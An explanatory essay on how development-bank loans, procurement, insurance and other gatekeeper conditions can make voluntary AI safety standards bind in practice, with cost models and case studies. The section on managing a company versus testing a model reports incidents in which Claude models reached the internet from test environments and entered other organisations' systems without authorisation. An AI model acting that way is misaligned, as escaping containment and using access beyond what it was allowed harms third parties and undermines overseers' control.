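# How lenders, buyers, insurers and mutual recognition can make voluntary AI safety standards bind

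## Voluntary AI standards and what it means for one to bind

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards set out how companies should build, test and run AI systems to prevent serious harm. Governments, international bodies, professional societies and AI companies have written hundreds of them, most since 2015. The majority are voluntary, meaning that no court or regulator will punish a company for ignoring them. In some other industries, almost everyone came to follow voluntary standards because a lender, customer, insurer or foreign authority would deal only with those who did. AI companies also want money, customers, insurance and access to foreign markets, so AI safety standards might gain force the same way.

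Such rules are usually called soft law. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the term to instruments that set substantive expectations but that government cannot directly enforce, such as private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programmes. Hard law means statutes and regulations. Governments often write soft law themselves, and they can sometimes enforce it indirectly. Marchant's example is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which could act against a company that publicly promised to follow a code and then did not. The offence would be the deception, regardless of what the code contained.

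Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, acknowledged that soft law tends to attract the "good guys" and miss the bad ones, that its wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and that companies sometimes use it to appear to be addressing a problem when they are not. He still thought it unavoidable for AI, because organisations can adopt and revise it quickly and it is not limited to one country.

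### Three meanings of "binding"

A standard is legally binding when a public authority can compel people to follow it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came under a legal duty of this kind on 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

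A standard binds by contract when two parties write it into an agreement. A supplier that breaks the standard can then lose the payment or the contract, or face a claim for damages. The duty applies only to those who signed and normally ends when the agreement does.

A standard is binding in practice when the consequences of ignoring it are serious enough that most of those it applies to comply, though no law requires them to. Standards bind to different degrees, and the evidence is how many comply and what happened to those who did not.

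The same standard can bind different groups in different ways. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, issued a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) traces how it became mandatory for some users. A 2017 executive order and a memo from the White House budget office gave federal agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing the framework, and an agency that did badly risked cuts to its IT budget request. Procurement rules required government contractors to follow it. It remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure, although Liu writes that the private sector began to adopt it as the default. Even the agencies' duty was easier to undo than a statute, since a later president can cancel an executive order with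 a signature.

President Trump recently used the word in another sense when he described a two-page AI safety accord to reporters as morally binding. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirement, and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. A moral commitment may well influence the people who made it, but a signatory that stopped following this one would risk little beyond embarrassment.

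### The main voluntary standards

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under these, an organisation should decide who answers for AI risk, work out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt, assess those risks, and act on them. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it.

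ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, also dates from 2023. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, responsibilities, records and reviews an organisation uses to run an activity. Outside auditors can check a company against the standard and issue a certificate, so a third party can easily demand certification.

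The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, came out in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of the most capable models. Its signatories commit to assess and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies one way to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act.

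In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added a reporting framework in 2025. Companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes their answers without grading them.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have also written their own safety frameworks. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In the original design of these frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, tests new models for it, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold. The company can rewrite the document. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, now requires large frontier developers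 to publish and follow such a framework, but lets them decide most of its content.

### Managing a company and testing a model

Some of these standards apply to the organisation and others to the model, but the difference is easy to miss because people call both "AI safety standards". An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 reads policies, interviews staff and looks for records that the company did what it planned. An evaluator gives a model tasks and scores the results, for example to test whether it can break into a computer network or whether it lies to its user when the truth would make a task harder to complete.

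Good procedures at a company do not guarantee that its models are safe, or the reverse. A careful company with complete records can release a dangerous model because nobody yet knows how to test for the danger, and a disorganised company can release a harmless one. Procedures may also stay much the same for years, while a test score applies to one version of one model in one set-up, and the next version may behave differently.

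Mascellino recounts four incidents before the September accord, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Reviewing procedures might have revealed the open route to the internet, but predicting that the models would use it as they did would have required testing them.

The EU code and the developers' own frameworks combine the two, since they are company procedures built around model tests. The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 focus much more on the organisation. A lender or insurer with no AI staff will find it far easier to file a certificate than to interpret a test score, and may end up with a standard that leaves the model largely unexamined.

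### What the early standards contained

The largest systematic record of AI soft law comes from the Center for Law, Science and Innovation at Arizona State University. Its researchers found 634 soft law programmes on AI governance that had appeared by 31 December 2019, the oldest from 2001. The work took a year and a half and covered 64 countries and regions, according to the ASU College of Law. The team described each programme with 14 variables, such as its origin and type, and labelled its text using 15 themes and 78 sub-themes.

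Recommendations and strategies made up 54% of the programmes and statements of principle another 25%, according to *Soft law 2.0*, an essay on the project for the OECD's AI policy site. Only 60 programmes were standards, and 16 were certification or similar voluntary schemes. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant for Brookings, reports that about 30% of the programmes in the database publicly mentioned any enforcement or implementation mechanism.

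They sorted those mechanisms by whether the resources came from inside or outside the organisation, and by whether the mechanism was an action (a "lever") or a person or group responsible for acting (a "role").

| | Inside the organisation | Outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, procedures, commitments, indicators, a budget | Verification by a third party, leverage over others such as suppliers |
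| Roles | Champions, dedicated units, committees, commitment from top executives | Committees |

The 30% figure overstates enforcement, because a programme could qualify by mentioning a training course, whether or not anyone ran it. An organisation also needs a reason to enforce the rules. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, Gutierrez (2021) holds that it must first believe enforcement serves its own interests, and only then does it create the mechanisms. *Soft law 2.0* lists several possible reasons, including reputation and the wish to head off stricter law, which led video-game publishers to create their own rating system. Another is access to something in demand, such as insurance cover or grant funding, that is open only to those who comply.

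The database ends before any of the standards described above appeared, and its most frequently labelled theme was education and the displacement of labour. Some soft law from that period has since become hard law. Pasqua traces parts of the EU's AI Act to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019.

The oversight arrangements have also improved. Under the September 2026 accord, companies should have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of them. That is more than most of the 634 programmes offered. The reasons to comply have changed much less. The signatories accepted in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, so they may be motivated partly by a wish to avoid legislation, as the video-game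 publishers were.

### Executive Order 14409

The clearest current example of a government rule with no direct enforcement is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to build two things, one of them a classified process for measuring an AI model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model that scores above a set threshold a "covered frontier model". The process measures only the model's capabilities, not how well the company is run.

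The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public one. The order also bars reading these provisions as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

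Liu calls the order "a textbook example of soft law". *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (WilmerHale, 2026) notes that the order relies on incentives to participate and does not require government approval for public release.

Outsiders know little about the framework. Officials had finished it by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). A day later, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with selected companies. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against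 it, with no outside check, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

Some observers think companies cannot really decline. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance and thinks a developer has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Events in June support her view. The export directive to Anthropic came ten days after the order. At the end of the month, according to the same report, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. Corporate customers could add to the pressure by asking vendors why they skipped the review. TechTarget's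 *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) lists vendor trust and enterprise procurement among the matters the order affects.

This makes it plausible that the order binds in practice, but does not establish it. The export directive came more than seven weeks before officials finished the framework, so it cannot have been a punishment for refusing to join. It did show developers that the government has separate legal powers and will use them at short notice. If the voluntary review has force, much of it probably comes from those powers. The secrecy also makes compliance hard to count, because people outside the selected companies do not know what a participant has agreed to do.

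### Gatekeepers

Most voluntary standards are not backed by export controls, so their force must come from elsewhere. A gatekeeper is a body that controls a benefit and can withhold it from those who do not meet a standard; the requirement it sets is a condition. Marchant raised this possibility for AI in 2019. Insurers could require a risk management programme before selling liability cover, as some had done with nanotechnology, funding agencies could tie grants to a code of conduct, and business partners could insist on certification. Gutierrez examined public and private buyers in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). Adding development banks and foreign authorities gives five levers: loans, grants, purchases, insurance, and recognition, by which one country or body accepts another's certificates or test results. A gatekeeper can often use its lever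 without a new statute, but only on those who want the benefit and have no better alternative.

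## When a condition changes behaviour

A gatekeeper's condition will lead a company to follow a safety standard, and make people safer, if five premises hold:

1. The benefit is worth more to the company than its outside option, the best alternative open to it if it refuses the condition.
2. The gatekeeper can tell a company that complies from one that does not.
3. The gatekeeper will really withhold the benefit from a company that does not comply.
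4. Complying costs the company less than losing the benefit would.
5. Following the standard reduces the risk.

The first four determine whether companies comply, and the fifth whether their compliance does any good.

### The company's calculation

A single inequality can express the first four premises. Let *V* be the benefit's value over the outside option and *c* the cost of complying. Let *d* be the chance that the gatekeeper detects non-compliance, and *w* the chance that it then withholds the benefit. A company that complies ends up with *V* − *c*. A company that ignores the standard keeps *V* unless the gatekeeper catches and refuses it, so on average it ends up with *V* − (*d* × *w* × *V*). Complying therefore pays when

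*d* × *w* × *V* > *c*

Suppose a contract is worth $50 million to a company, following the standard would cost it $10 million, *d* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.6. If the company has no alternative to the contract, its expected loss from ignoring the standard is 0.5 × 0.6 × $50 million, or $15 million. That is more than the cost of following the standard, so it complies. If it could earn $30 million from another customer instead, *V* falls to $20 million and the expected loss to $6 million, so it does not comply. With these values of *d* and *w*, any alternative worth more than about $17 million would change its decision.

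Better inspection could restore the incentive to comply. If detection were certain, the expected loss would rise to $12 million, which again exceeds the cost of complying. If refusal were certain but the probability of detection stayed at 0.5, the expected loss would rise only to $10 million, which equals the cost, so the company would have no reason to prefer either course.

The inequality assumes that gatekeepers never refuse a compliant company by mistake. If this buyer wrongly turned away one compliant company in ten, complying would raise the company's chance of keeping the contract by 0.2 instead of 0.3. Even with no alternative customer, the company would only just recover its $10 million.

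It also assumes that companies cannot fake compliance. If $2 million of paperwork reduced the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected loss on the $50 million contract would be $3 million. Faking compliance would then cost $5 million in total, half as much as real compliance. Companies may therefore fake compliance if a gatekeeper accepts documents without checking whether they are accurate.

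### Where the premises can fail

Companies may have better alternatives than a gatekeeper expects. A rival lender or insurer may offer the same benefit without the condition, and a company that sells worldwide may be able to do without one country's contracts. The companies that would have to change most also have the most reason to look elsewhere. The condition can then apply mainly to companies that would have followed the standard anyway, much as Marchant found that soft law attracts the "good guys". Gatekeepers can reduce this problem by setting the same condition, since a company can't avoid getting a certificate by switching insurers if they all require it.

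How easily a gatekeeper can recognise compliance depends largely on the wording of the standard. Political scientists who study international agreements rate rules by how strongly they oblige the parties, how precise they are, and how much authority they give a third party to interpret and apply them. Hard law rates highly on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. Governments often choose soft law deliberately because it is easier to agree on, leaves room to learn when the facts are uncertain, and requires them to give up less sovereignty. A gatekeeper can add obligation by putting a standard into a contract, and can act as the third party that applies it. Precision is harder to add, and the vague wording that let the drafters agree may leave the gatekeeper with little to check.

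Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, find this weakness in ISO/IEC 42001, which lets each business choose its own objectives and technical details. They contrast this with a Chinese standard for generative AI that sets numerical limits. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

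A gatekeeper could easily check those numbers, but a precise standard may still do little to reduce risk. For example, a developer could train its model on questions like those in the test and improve the model's score much more than its behaviour. Hadfield and Clark note that the Chinese rules' effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size, because they may need much the same records and audits as large ones. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites research in which a 200% increase in compliance costs could move a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. A startup in that position may give up the benefit and carry on as before. A gatekeeper that wants more companies to comply will be tempted to accept an easier standard, which lowers *c* but may also remove the requirements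 that improved safety.

### Whether the gatekeeper will refuse

Gatekeepers lose business when they refuse a client, so they have reason to refuse only if they expect to avoid losses greater than the profit they give up. Suppose an insurer would earn $3 million from a client that ignores the standard, and estimates that the client's carelessness adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a $100 million claim. Refusing would save an expected $2 million in claims but give up $3 million in profit, so the insurer sells the policy. If the claim would be $200 million, the expected saving rises to $4 million and the insurer refuses. Gatekeepers count only the losses they would bear themselves. An accident that does $10 billion of damage counts as $100 million to an insurer whose policy pays no more than that.

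Legal scholars have long studied the same problem in finance. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main perpetrators or beneficiaries of misconduct but could prevent it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. He called this "gatekeeper liability" when they could disrupt the misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Because these gatekeepers may have to pay if they fail to refuse, they have a reason to turn away even a profitable client. A lender or customer that sets an AI safety condition may face no such penalty for waiving it.

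Reputation might give firms a reason to be careful even without the threat of a lawsuit. *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* (Gerner-Beuerle, 2009) explains how this could work for investment banks. A bank that presents a weak company to investors as a strong one loses their trust. It then has to sell its next offering at a discount and charge lower fees to the companies that hire it. But Gerner-Beuerle finds that this works only if the market is competitive and its users can tell careful banks from careless ones. It was doubtful that auditing met even the first condition, since four firms audited about 80% of public companies in the United States and Europe after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

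More competition among gatekeepers can also make things worse. If nobody can see how careful each gatekeeper is, companies will tend to choose whichever asks the fewest questions, and every new gatekeeper makes it easier for them to turn down a strict one.

Gatekeepers often depend for their income on the companies they check. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this among the well-known flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with gatekeepers' temptation to avoid liability instead of preventing wrongdoing. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) adds that the corporate insiders who hire outside compliance checkers may not want them to stop the company profiting from a breach. A public buyer has an advantage because it pays the company, though it may need the product too much to refuse it.

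Tuch examines a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to require less of gatekeepers. Gatekeepers would report any suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, as under anti-money-laundering rules, and gain immunity from later legal action over what they reported. They would not have to turn the client away, so they could act earlier and at less cost. Tuch supports the proposal but thinks the immunity is hard to get right. Broad immunity gives gatekeepers little reason to keep checking once they have reported, while narrow immunity makes reporting a further burden on top of their existing duties.

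Governments can also order companies to act as gatekeepers. *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require firms to include a right to inspect third parties in their contracts, and to pressure or punish any that commit violations. This extends the reach of regulators with few resources, but badly designed rules could give the firms broad powers with no one to hold them accountable.

### Licences, taxes, liability and boycotts

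A company that refuses a condition loses a particular benefit but can lawfully carry on. Conditions are easily confused with other deterrents to unsafe conduct, such as legally required licences, but a company that lacks one of those licences must stop the activity, move elsewhere or break the law.

A company can pay a tax on its conduct and change nothing, whereas a condition normally withholds the whole benefit unless the company meets it. Insurers can charge riskier clients more, which works much like a tax, or decline to cover them, which enforces a condition. Tomei and colleagues describe a commercial property case in which insurers raised prices in areas prone to natural disasters. Owners responded by fitting new roofs and accepting higher deductibles, though they could have kept their old roofs and paid more.

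A condition applies before any harm occurs, whereas liability makes a company pay afterwards, provided that the victims can prove their case and the company has the money. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes making protection from liability conditional on certification. Developers could choose to seek certification from private bodies authorised by a government. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for harm) when other people misuse their models. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that stopped complying.

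The protection would be worth roughly what a developer expects to lose in such claims without it, so few developers would seek it if courts rarely held them responsible for misuse. It would also give certified developers less reason to take precautions that the certificate did not require, a problem like the one Tuch found with broad immunity.

A gatekeeper that sets a condition tells a company in advance what it must do to get the benefit. In a boycott, by contrast, customers refuse to deal with a company to punish it or press it to change, and they may never say what would satisfy them.

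### The case for market governance

Tomei and colleagues argue that market incentives should be a key part of AI governance alongside regulation. They examine insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence (the checks investors make before committing money). They think many large companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure or manage what might go wrong. A developer that reduces its risks could therefore attract more investment, get better terms and win more contracts, which would give its competitors a reason to copy it.

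They use a formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI investment:

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Take a project with an expected return of $100 million, a σ of $40 million and a λ of 1. Its risk-adjusted value is $60 million. A safety standard that cost $10 million and halved σ would raise this to $70 million, so the investor should want it. With a λ of only 0.25, the standard would lower the value from $90 million to $85 million, so the investor should skip it. Tomei and colleagues think λ is low during periods of AI hype. Unfortunately, companies also build a lot of AI during those periods.

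The formula counts the investor's own returns and, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out harm to other people unless someone explicitly adds it. This matters a great deal for AI because most victims of a biological attack, for example, would never have bought or invested in the model that helped the attacker. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. They call for standardised disclosures, such as how much computing power a developer spends on safety work, so that insurers, buyers and investors can compare companies.

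The examples from other industries give limited support to the idea that markets can prevent a disaster. Zoom brought in outside security auditors after its weak encryption had attracted scrutiny. BP's investors demanded fuller disclosure after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost the company $65 billion. In both cases the pressure came once the problem was public, but a developer's inadequate safety testing could remain hidden until a model caused serious harm.

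### Regulatory markets

Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, of Anthropic, propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. The law would require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, though they could choose which and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. To stop them from competing on leniency as well, the government would check their results and could suspend or revoke their licences.

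One example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which frontier developers had to hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would assess whether each company's work justified high confidence that a model would not help non-state actors produce dangerous toxins. They would decide what counted as high confidence and revise their judgement as methods improved.

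The government would still have to be willing to refuse. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators, which want AI companies' business, might help those companies cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the US aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded. Supervising five or ten private regulators might be easier than supervising a thousand AI companies, but a government that neglected the job would see similar failures.

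Frontier AI may also have too few developers for a competitive market of regulators. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies would struggle to support one, because each regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) objects instead that market-based alternatives to insurance try to recreate what already exists, since insurance is a mature industry that governments largely know how to regulate. But developers can go without insurance unless the law requires it, whereas Hadfield and Clark's proposal would require them to have a regulator.

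### A developer that earns little from the gatekeeper

A frontier developer may get only a small part of its income from any one gatekeeper, including a government. Suppose an agency offers a contract worth $50 million, but meeting its safety standard would delay a new model by a month and cost the developer $200 million in sales. At the odds used earlier, the developer can expect to lose $15 million by ignoring the standard. Even if the agency caught every violation and always refused the contract, the loss would rise only to $50 million. The developer therefore does better to give up the contract than to meet the standard, however strictly the agency inspects.

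Other gatekeepers could make up the difference by adopting the same standard, because the developer would have to pay for the delay only once. Twenty customers with contracts and odds like the agency's would together put an expected $300 million at risk, more than the $200 million the delay would cost. If each customer set a different requirement, the developer's costs would rise along with the benefits of complying, and the customers would lose much of this advantage.

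Customers as a group seem able to win concessions. Tomei and colleagues report that, to maintain sales, AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses. But an indemnity compensates the customer without necessarily making the model safer, and customers may be satisfied with compensation alone.

The agency could ask for less, such as outside testing without a delay. If that cost $5 million, the original $15 million of expected loss would be enough. But a test that cannot delay a release provides much weaker protection when it finds something dangerous.

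A government can also use its legal powers, as the United States did with its export directive to Anthropic in June 2026, but the developer is then obeying an order rather than meeting a condition.

### A model that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify it. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed models.

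Open-weight models weaken one of the more promising places to set conditions, which is access to cloud computing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models in use, describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers developing advanced AI. Financial regulators place a similar requirement on banks to combat money laundering. The review also cites Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made this approach partly obsolete, because their users do not all depend on a few cloud providers.

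Gatekeepers still have some influence over the developer before it publishes the model's weights. If it wants computing power, investment or government contracts, they can insist on seeing test results first. Once the weights are public, withdrawing a contract will not retrieve the copies people have downloaded. A condition that relies on catching problems after release, as many contracts do, therefore comes too late for the most serious risks of an open model.

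Conditions can still bind deployers, the organisations that use AI systems built by others. A hospital running a downloaded model still wants insurance, and its insurer can set conditions just as it could for a closed model. But the developer may be abroad and have no contract with the hospital, so the hospital may have to produce the safety evidence itself. That raises its compliance costs, and the hospital may know much less about the model than the developer does.

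Someone who runs the model privately and wants nothing from a gatekeeper has a *V* of zero, so no amount of inspection will make compliance worthwhile. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments will struggle to regulate bad actors as powerful models spread online, and that this problem requires other tools. Open models also weaken the conditions that closed developers place on their users. A person who loses access to a closed model for misusing it can download an open one that is only a few months behind.

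## Development bank loans

Development banks are government-owned lenders that finance roads, power stations, banks and businesses, mostly in poorer countries and often on better terms than commercial lenders offer. The World Bank lends to governments. Its sister organisation, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), lends to private companies and buys shares in them. IFC committed a record $71.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Investment in Emerging Markets* (Graf, Nedayvoda and Smeets, 2026).

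Most of that money comes with conditions. IFC's eight Performance Standards cover risk management, labour, pollution, community health and safety, land and resettlement, biodiversity, indigenous peoples and cultural heritage. No law requires companies to follow these standards, but companies that borrow from IFC agree by contract to do so.

### From a standard to a loan covenant

When a company applies for a loan to build, for example, a textile dye works that will discharge into a river, IFC first screens the project against a list of activities it will not finance. It then assigns a risk category, which determines how closely it will review the project. Category A is for projects whose possible harm is "diverse, irreversible, or unprecedented", category B for limited and mostly reversible harm, and category C for little or none. For loans to governments, the World Bank's *Environmental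 and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* uses four classes, from high risk to low.

IFC's specialists next compare the company's plans with the standards and write an environmental and social action plan that lists the gaps. The dye works might have to build a water treatment plant by a certain date and hire someone qualified to run it. The standards and the action plan then go into the loan agreement as covenants, which are promises the lender can enforce.

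IFC can pay the loan in stages and make a payment conditional on an item in the plan. If the treatment plant must be running before the second payment, a company that skips it has to finish the dye works with half the money. IFC has much less to withhold once it has paid in full.

The company then reports regularly to IFC, which monitors the project and adds a corrective action plan if it finds new gaps. If the company still does not comply, IFC can declare a default and demand early repayment where the agreement allows it.

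People living downstream can complain to the company, which must have a grievance procedure. They can also go to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), which is independent of IFC's management and reports to its board. The CAO can mediate between the residents and the company, or investigate whether IFC followed its own policies. If it finds that IFC did not, IFC's management draws up a plan of action for the board to approve. The company must agree to any step that involves it.

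The last stage is remedy, such as cleaning the river or compensating people who fished in it. IFC expects the company to carry this out and pay for it.

### How the standards reached private banks

Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003 as a common way to manage environmental and social risk in large projects. A 2006 revision adopted IFC's Performance Standards for projects in low- and middle-income countries and cut the minimum project size from $50 million to $10 million. The principles now also cover some corporate loans of at least $50 million. One principle deals with covenants and another with independent monitoring.

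According to BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks, a signatory may not finance a client that will not or cannot comply. Nearly 130 financial institutions had signed by June 2024, according to IFC (2024). Other development banks also drew on IFC's standards, and *The IFC at a Crossroads* reports that nearly all of them now have protections comparable to the labour standard IFC introduced in 2006. A company planning a dam could therefore face much the same requirements from many different lenders.

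IFC estimates that its standards influenced $4.5 trillion of finance in emerging markets over a decade (Geary and Willis, 2025, *IFC standards review is chance for more responsible global finance*). This is IFC's own figure, and it can count money as "influenced" even if the project would have been built the same way without the standards.

The signatories do little to police each other. Each must undergo an independent review at least every three years, based on a sample of its transactions, and publish a summary. Each decides how to apply the principles to a client. To stay within competition law, the signatories rule out collective boycotts, so a company that one bank turns away can still apply to another.

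Researchers have mostly studied the banks and their loans. *Banking on the equator* (2007) found that banks that adopted the Equator Principles were larger than those that did not and had different social and environmental policies, and concluded that banks adopt the principles to signal responsible conduct. *The Equator Principles*, a study based on earlier research, interviews and banks' reports, found that the principles did not significantly change the institutions that signed. *The impact of equator principles on project loans* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) found that companies borrowing from signatories paid lower interest margins and attracted more lenders. Better loan terms give borrowers a reason to accept the conditions, but they don't show that the projects do less environmental harm.

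Four of the largest US banks, JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, left the Equator Principles in early 2024. All four said the principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*). But outsiders will find that harder to check than a signatory's published review.

### What happens after the contract is signed

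Since its 2017 financial year, IFC has put more than half of its new long-term money into banks, insurers and funds, which then lend or invest it. IFC requires these intermediaries to run a system for managing environmental and social risk and, for riskier lending, to apply the Performance Standards to their own clients. Applying the standards to those clients therefore depends on two contracts instead of one: IFC's with the intermediary and the intermediary's with the client.

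CAO (2025) examined 25 of these investments, made in the 2017 to 2022 financial years. CAO staff read IFC's files and sent it questions. They asked to interview the teams behind five of the investments, but IFC declined and answered in writing. CAO deliberately weighted the sample towards risky clients. Ten of the 25 investments were in the highest risk category, which accounted for about 3% of IFC's annual commitments to intermediaries in that period. The results therefore give a good idea of how the method fails, but not of how often it fails across the whole portfolio.

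IFC set the right requirements in 23 of the 25 cases but did much worse at finding out whether anyone followed them. Fifteen intermediaries other than private equity funds had to apply the Performance Standards. They often reviewed projects using checklists with little analysis, and the CAO found limited evidence that they made sure clients carried out their action plans. In most of these cases, IFC did not consistently keep enough information to know how the projects were performing.

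Some clients may not have understood what they were agreeing to. IFC gave ten of the intermediaries money for general purposes, and in six of those cases the CAO found no evidence that IFC had adequately discussed with the client what the standards would mean for its business.

IFC also gave up leverage by paying too early. It paid several high-risk clients before they had to complete key items, such as setting up the risk management system. In an example from the CAO, IFC pays on 15 March and an action falls due on 30 June, but the client's annual report is not due until the following March, so IFC might not check the action for almost a year after paying. Four of the 25 investments were subordinated loans designed to absorb a bank's losses if it failed. Such loans usually do not let IFC demand early repayment, even if the bank ignores the standards.

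Supervision of private equity funds was better. IFC usually has the right to review a fund's checks on its first three investments and on every category A project, often before the fund commits its money. IFC also increased its environmental and social specialists for intermediaries from the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff in 2006 to 30 in 2025, although by then it had more than 1,000 active investments in intermediaries.

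The Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) uses a more representative sample. Each year the evaluators randomly select 40% of the investments that IFC's board approved five years earlier and that are far enough along to judge. IFC staff rate these investments, and the evaluators check the ratings. In 2021–23, 51% were rated "mostly successful" or better, up from 41% in 2016–18 but slightly below the 53% of 2013–15. The rating combines environmental and social effects with business performance, economic sustainability and private sector development, so these figures are not compliance rates.

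### The Tata Mundra power plant

In 2008 IFC lent $450 million to Coastal Gujarat Power, a subsidiary of the Indian company Tata Power, for a 4,000-megawatt coal power plant at Mundra in Gujarat. The loan agreement required the company to follow an environmental and social action plan and allowed IFC to withdraw its support if the company did not. People who fished and farmed nearby said that the plant polluted the air, damaged their water supply and reduced their catch. The CAO investigated and criticised IFC's supervision of the project, but the residents could not make IFC use its powers under the loan agreement.

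The residents sued IFC in Washington in 2015. IFC argued that as an international organisation it had complete immunity. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.*, decided on 27 February 2019, the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue in US courts over some commercial activities. The lower courts later dismissed the case because it was essentially about conduct in India, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022, so no court decided whether IFC owed the residents anything.

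By then IFC was under pressure to deal with harm from its projects. An external review reported in 2020 that 13% of IFC's remedial actions were fully adequate and nearly half were unsatisfactory, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian campaign group. In 2021, IFC and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), which insures investors against political risk, began work on a remedy policy. Their boards approved it in April 2025 for a three-year trial.

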